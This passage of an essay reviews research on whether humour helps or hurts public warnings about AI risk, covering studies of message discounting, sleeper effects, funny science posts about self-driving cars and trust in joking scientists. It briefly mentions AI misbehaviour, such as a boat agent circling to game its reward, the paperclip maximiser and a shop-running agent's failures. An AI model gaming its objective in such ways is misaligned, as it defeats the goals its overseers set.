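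Romantic comedies do the same thing more slowly. An obstacle keeps two people apart, and by the end it has become part of their happiness. Mangrum thinks many writers gave the computer that role. One of the first was William Marchant, whose play *The Desk Set* (1955) is about how office workers will get along with a computer. Some seventy years later, Linda, the second-hand care robot in *Ann Droid*, also goes from nuisance to companion.

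Mangrum also describes a more critical kind of comedy, the "Great Tech-Industrial Joke", about the gap between what technology companies promise and what they deliver. For example, a company announces that it is saving the world, but its product only processes emails a bit faster. *Silicon Valley* used this joke for years. The joke criticizes the industry fairly, but it prepares audiences poorly for warnings about AI because it mocks companies for achieving too little. People who have learned to laugh at grand claims about technology may well laugh at the claim that AI could end the world.

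Reviewers liked Mangrum's book but had reservations about comedy and a few about his approach. ASAP/Journal's *Review of Ben Mangrum’s The Comedy of Computation* describes comedy's happy endings as an uneasy truce that hides discomfort. Its example is an episode of the technology podcast *Hard Fork* in which the hosts resisted most of what Karen Hao, a critic of the AI industry, said, then moved directly to a cheerful segment about absurd AI-generated creatures with mock-Italian names. The review also says that Mangrum pays more attention to plots than to how particular gags work. A misread instruction is a gag, and a writer can use it in a story that ends as badly as *Dr. Strangelove*, the film from which Mangrum borrowed his subtitle.

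Marshall (2026), in *Kate Marshall reviews The Comedy of Computation*, mainly wishes the book were more playful. Marshall lives next door to one of the world's largest data centres and worries about the groundwater and the electricity grid. Marshall still finds automation funny and feels guilty about it, so at least one person can laugh at automation and still worry about it.

The larger difficulty is that we can't tell what audiences take from a comedy by studying only what the play or film offers them. The fear in Mangrum's examples is also mostly of becoming obsolete. Getting used to the machine is a sensible response to that fear, and office workers did get used to mainframes and email. It would be a poor response to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which kills everyone.

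### Four different effects

Arguments about whether comedy helps or hurts often run several effects together. Take someone who has just watched Mickey Mouse flood the workshop:

- Attention means that they watch to the end, or send the clip to a friend.
- Understanding means that they can explain why the broom keeps going once the cauldron is full.
- Concern means that they think a real system could behave like this and that it would matter.
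- Action means that they do something about it, such as limiting what an AI agent can spend or supporting a law.

Any of these can happen without the next. The paperclip story has had plenty of attention from people who think it is silly.

The best overall evidence is *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018), which combines the results of 89 studies on humour and persuasion from several fields. It reports each effect as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when there is a perfect one. Squaring *r* gives the share of the differences between people that humour accounts for.

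| Outcome | Correlation with humour (*r*) | Share of the differences (*r*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion overall | .13 | 1.7% |
| Knowledge | .23 | 5.3% |
| Attitudes | .12 | 1.4% |
| Intention to act | .09 | 0.8% |

Humour affects what people learn more than it affects their opinions, and it barely changes what they intend to do. One would expect roughly this of jokes about comic servants, since a listener has to understand a little to laugh. But people can learn exactly what happens in a story and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, as some readers of Amelia Bedelia probably have about AI.

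The results for learning are less consistent when the humour is about the environment, which is closer to AI risk than most advertising is. In *The Differential Effects of Humor on Three Scientific Issues*, Yeo, Su and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Kaltenbacher and Drews of research on humour about environmental problems. The review found that jokes mostly raised awareness but had mixed effects on learning, perceptions and behaviour.

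### "Just a joke"

A listener can follow a funny warning closely and still dismiss it as "just a joke" when forming an opinion. Researchers call this message discounting, and they measure it by asking how far people agree with statements such as "It would be easy to dismiss this video as simply a joke." Raskin's idea that joking is a separate mode of communication may explain why it happens.

Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne published two influential studies of discounting in 2007. In the first, 212 students each read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found their monologue funnier tended to follow it more closely and argue with it less, but were also more likely to dismiss it as a joke. Cacciatore, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *That’s some positive energy*, summarize this as closer but less critical processing. But the students themselves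 judged how funny the monologues were, so those who already agreed with Maher may have found them funnier.

The second study dealt with that problem by varying the jokes. The researchers took material based on Chris Rock's comedy that criticized medical research for being market-driven. They wrote a funnier and a more serious version, each with and without Rock's name, and gave each of 204 students one of the four. The students followed the funny and serious versions about equally closely but discounted the funny ones more. Recall was about 62% for the funny versions and 39% for the serious ones. At first the funny versions were no more persuasive than the serious ones, but after a week the researchers found a sleeper effect, which is persuasion that appears only after a delay.

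The usual explanation is that people forget their reason for dismissing a message sooner than they forget the message. Suppose the argument in a funny warning would move someone 10 points towards its conclusion, but dismissing it as a joke takes away 9. The immediate net effect is 1 point. If a week later the argument's effect has faded to 7 points and the dismissal takes away only 2, the net effect has grown to 5.

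Walter and colleagues looked for a sleeper effect of humour across their studies and did not find support for one. Such a delayed effect would suit comic warnings well. Someone could laugh at the monkey's paw as a teenager, think no more about it, and remember it years later while giving an AI agent access to a bank account. Nabi's result is a reason to keep testing the idea, but not a good reason to expect that people who shrug off a funny warning today will take it seriously later.

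The kind of joke also seems to matter. *Using humor to engage the public on climate change* (2019) describes an experiment in which 141 students each watched a two-minute video. One group saw a playful Weather Channel clip about climate change ruining small talk. It made fun of people on both sides, including two surfers who quarrel about the weather. A second group saw a clip from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, in which a fake climate scientist complains about how much work it takes to fool the world into believing in global warming. A control group saw a news report about a Ferris wheel accident.

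The students quickly discounted the Weather Channel's clip. *The Onion*'s clip made them think harder, connect it with what they already knew, and argue back. Arguing back usually counts against a persuasive message, but here the joke may be meant to provoke it, since the scientist's claim is false and viewers are supposed to reject it. The experiment can't show which feature made the difference, because *The Onion*'s clip was not only one-sided but also more critical and more ironic.

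A drawback of irony is that some viewers take it literally, as the genie does with a wish. They hear a man say ironically that global warming is a conspiracy and conclude that he means it.

The stories about Anthropic's shop were mostly playful in the Weather Channel's way, at least before the headlines about ruthless vending machines. Readers didn't have to work out what position a joke about tungsten cubes was meant to support. That probably helped the story spread, and it also made it easy to set aside.

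### Two self-driving cars

Yeo and colleagues tested material on AI, global warming and microbiomes. They ran the experiment online in September and October 2020 with American adults, 2,212 of whom saw the material on AI.

Each of these participants looked at a Twitter conversation that a fictional scientist, Dr. Jamie Devon, had started with a cartoon of two self-driving cars. University of Georgia's *Using humor in communication helps scientists connect, build trust* describes the four versions:

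- In the plain version, the text gives facts about the technology.
- In the satirical version, the cars politely adjust to each other, and all is well "unless the slab of meat inside interferes with its A.I. mode."
- In the third version, the cars state the facts themselves, as though they could think and talk.
- In the last version, the cars tell the joke about the slab of meat.

Replies from two invented users reinforced each version. The researchers also varied the post's popularity, showing half the participants a post with 5 likes and 3 retweets and the other half one with about 1,200 likes and 712 retweets. They randomly assigned people to the eight resulting combinations. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how funny the conversation was and how strongly they agreed that they would like, retweet or share the original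 post.

The jokes made the cartoon only slightly more amusing. The plain version already scored 4.22 for amusement, perhaps because the cartoon was charming without a joke. Satire or talking cars alone each added about a third of a point, and the two together added a little over half a point. The version people saw accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in amusement.

Each extra point of amusement went with about 0.6 of a point more willingness to share the post, and the link was stronger in people who generally seek out humour. The researchers conclude that humour can increase engagement by amusing people. Their figures suggest the overall benefit is small, because among equally amused people, those who had seen a joke version were slightly less willing to share it than those who had seen the plain one. The table adds the two effects for someone with a typical appetite for humour.

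| Version | Added amusement | Change in willingness through amusement | Remaining change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking cars | +0.341 | +0.211 | −0.261 | −0.050 |
| Satire | +0.338 | +0.208 | −0.163 | +0.045 |
| Both | +0.575 | +0.355 | −0.174 | +0.181 |

Even the best version raised willingness to share by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Only the remaining change for the talking cars was clearly different from zero by the researchers' strict standard, so the other two may be noise. If the pattern is real, a joke that fails to amuse people makes them slightly less willing to share. The link between amusement and sharing is also only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the jokes but couldn't control how funny people found them. People who like robots might both laugh more and share more.

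The experiment is about attention. The researchers tested what people knew about AI only before showing them the cartoon, and the sharing scale doesn't measure what anyone learned or feared. The cartoon wouldn't have taught them much about misalignment anyway. Its joke is that the human is the dangerous part of the car, so a viewer who accepted it would trust the machine more and might be less likely to want the handle that Wiener insisted on.

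The results for the other two topics give a reason for caution. Jokes about microbiomes worked much like the ones about AI, and a combination of two kinds of humour again did best, but the versions about global warming produced no clear differences in amusement. This may be because all of them, including the one meant as a comparison, had a cartoon with human features. Yeo and colleagues also suggest that humour may work differently on a subject that people have argued about for years. Two years before ChatGPT, their participants rated themselves as moderately well informed about AI, at 4.24 out of 7, compared with 4.87 for global warming. An audience with strong opinions about AI might now react more like the one for global warming.

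Saying that one would share a post is also easier than doing something, so Cacciatore and colleagues recorded whether people left a comment. In October 2018 they showed 1,524 American adults a scientist's post that contained wordplay, characters with human features, both kinds of humour, or no joke. People who found the post funnier were more likely to comment. Commenting is a real act, but a much smaller one than changing how one uses AI or what one asks of a government.

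### How serious the problem seems

On McGraw and Warren's benign violation view, any funny warning risks making the problem seem harmless. McGraw later supervised a dissertation that tested a similar idea, Schiro's *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices* (2016). Schiro ran four studies, with 491, 235, 178 and 81 participants, using messages about dangers such as drunk driving and texting while driving.

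In the smallest study, Schiro matched each of ten funny public-service advertisements with a heart-warming one. In the funny advertisement about seat belts, two men hang upside down in a wrecked car and congratulate each other on not getting a ticket. This is nearly a joke about specification gaming, because the men have met the police's measure of safe driving. In the heart-warming one, a little girl reminds her father to buckle up. Each of the 81 students watched one advertisement and then rated how serious the problem it addressed was.

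Those who saw a funny advertisement rated the problem at 5.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.55 for those who saw a heart-warming one. They also felt less sympathy and concern. Their intention to act was slightly lower, at 3.14 against 3.50, but a gap that size could easily be chance in so small a group. The result is puzzling because these students didn't find the funny advertisements significantly funnier than the others, although an earlier group had. An attempted joke may make a problem seem less serious even if people don't find it funny.

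Schiro then combined all four studies and found two opposing effects. The more people liked an advertisement, the more serious they thought the problem was (*r* = .40) and the more they intended to act (.46). With liking held constant, funnier advertisements went with lower ratings of seriousness (−.15) and weaker intentions (−.11). People tend to like funny advertisements, so the effects mostly cancelled out. The net effect of using humour was −.04 on seriousness and −.06 on intentions, and neither was reliably different from zero.

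There is some evidence that laughter trivializes a warning, but also some that people will listen to something they enjoy. Schiro concludes that a funny advertisement can still be worth making because more people may see it. If a serious message persuades 5% of the people it reaches and a funny one persuades 4%, the funny one needs an audience only a quarter larger to persuade as many people. A funny story about AI can probably draw an audience that much larger than a technical report's. The story would be much less useful if the few people who needed persuading, such as the engineers who design a system or the officials who regulate it, would have read the report anyway.

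Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether humour reduces concern about a risk. Moyer-Gusé and colleagues found in 2011 that humour could make a risk seem less severe. But in a later experiment with 161 women, a funny story line about unprotected sex made unintended pregnancy seem more serious than the same story with the humour edited out. It also reduced the women's intentions to take the risk.

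Research on climate satire is similarly divided. Cacciatore and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Skurka and others in which humorous videos made people more willing to take part in activism than serious ones did, but left their sense of the risk unchanged. In another experiment that year, Anderson and Becker found that satire from *The Onion* raised both belief in climate change and the sense of risk among people who hadn't thought the issue especially important. The first result suggests that the four effects don't have to happen in order, since people can become more willing to act without becoming more worried, perhaps because the joke makes the subject less depressing to think about.

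Differences in what the jokes make fun of may explain the disagreement. *The Onion*'s clip ridicules people who deny the danger, so a viewer who laughs along is siding with those who take it seriously. In the advertisement with the upside-down car, the accident itself is the joke. If this guess is right, a story that mocks Klapaucius for ordering Nothing should make people more careful about their instructions, while one that mocks a robot for shooting a light switch should make them less worried about robots.

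Existing studies can't settle the question, because few vary one feature of a joke at a time. Miczo and Zhao, in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 47 articles and found that most compared a funny item with one that wasn't funny, and two such items usually differ in many ways. None of the experiments here showed people a comic AI failure, such as the boat circling in its lagoon, and then asked what they thought had gone wrong or whether it worried them.

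### How funny, and for whom

A warning can also be too funny. Walter and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humour up to a point and then fell. Cacciatore and colleagues describe a compatible result from Roth and others, who compared video clips that were slightly, moderately and very enjoyable. Viewers thought most carefully about the moderately enjoyable clips and relied more on quick impressions for the other two kinds.

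Kubrick seems to have worked this out without experiments when he cut the custard-pie fight from *Dr. Strangelove*. The result is less encouraging for *Rick and Morty*, which tries to be as funny as possible all the time. A viewer who is laughing hard at the Meeseeks may have little attention left for why killing Jerry would satisfy the wording of his request.

The right amount of humour also differs from person to person. University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) reports two studies led by Nick Carcioppolo, who used surveys and experiments to group people by how open they are to persuasion by jokes. The conclusion was that a funny message's success depends on its audience, which fits what Yeo and colleagues found about people who seek out humour.

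Walter and colleagues add that jokes related to the message work better on people who already care about the subject. That favors a speaker like Soares, whose audience at Google had come to hear about AI and whose broom example was itself the argument. A general audience is less likely to have that interest. Jokes may get such people to listen, but the average effects on opinions and intentions are too small for a speaker to count on jokes to change either.

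### The person telling the joke

People also tend to think better of someone whose warning amuses them. In *Wit meets wisdom*, Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues analysed answers about the same self-driving cars, apparently from the same 2,212 people, but looked at opinions of Dr. Devon and the post. For each extra point of amusement, people liked the scientist about half a point more and agreed about half a point more strongly that the conversation was a legitimate and appropriate source of scientific information.

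A cartoon made Dr. Devon's post seem more trustworthy to participants who enjoyed it, even though they knew nothing about Dr. Devon except the title and the claim to be a scientist. The researchers had thought people might take a funny scientist less seriously, and the result worried them a little. Frank and colleagues point out that someone with no expertise, or with bad intentions, could use humour in the same way. Frank told the University of Georgia that humour is a "double-edged sword" because people may accept a joke in place of a fact.

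The jokes in that experiment were gentle, and sharper ones can have the reverse effect. Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, had 723 people listen to a scientist talking about renewable energy with gentle satire, harsh satire or none. Listeners found both satirical versions more aggressive than the plain one, and those who found the talk more aggressive trusted the scientist less.

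This gives AI companies an advantage when they tell funny stories about their own products. Anthropic informed the public about a real failure when it wrote that it would not hire Claudius. If readers reacted like the people who saw Dr. Devon's cars, those who laughed also liked the company more and found it more believable. Jobs wanted much the same from the Macintosh's joke about IBM. An outside critic who mocks Anthropic over the same shop has a harder job, because the audience may hear the joke as an attack and trust the critic less.
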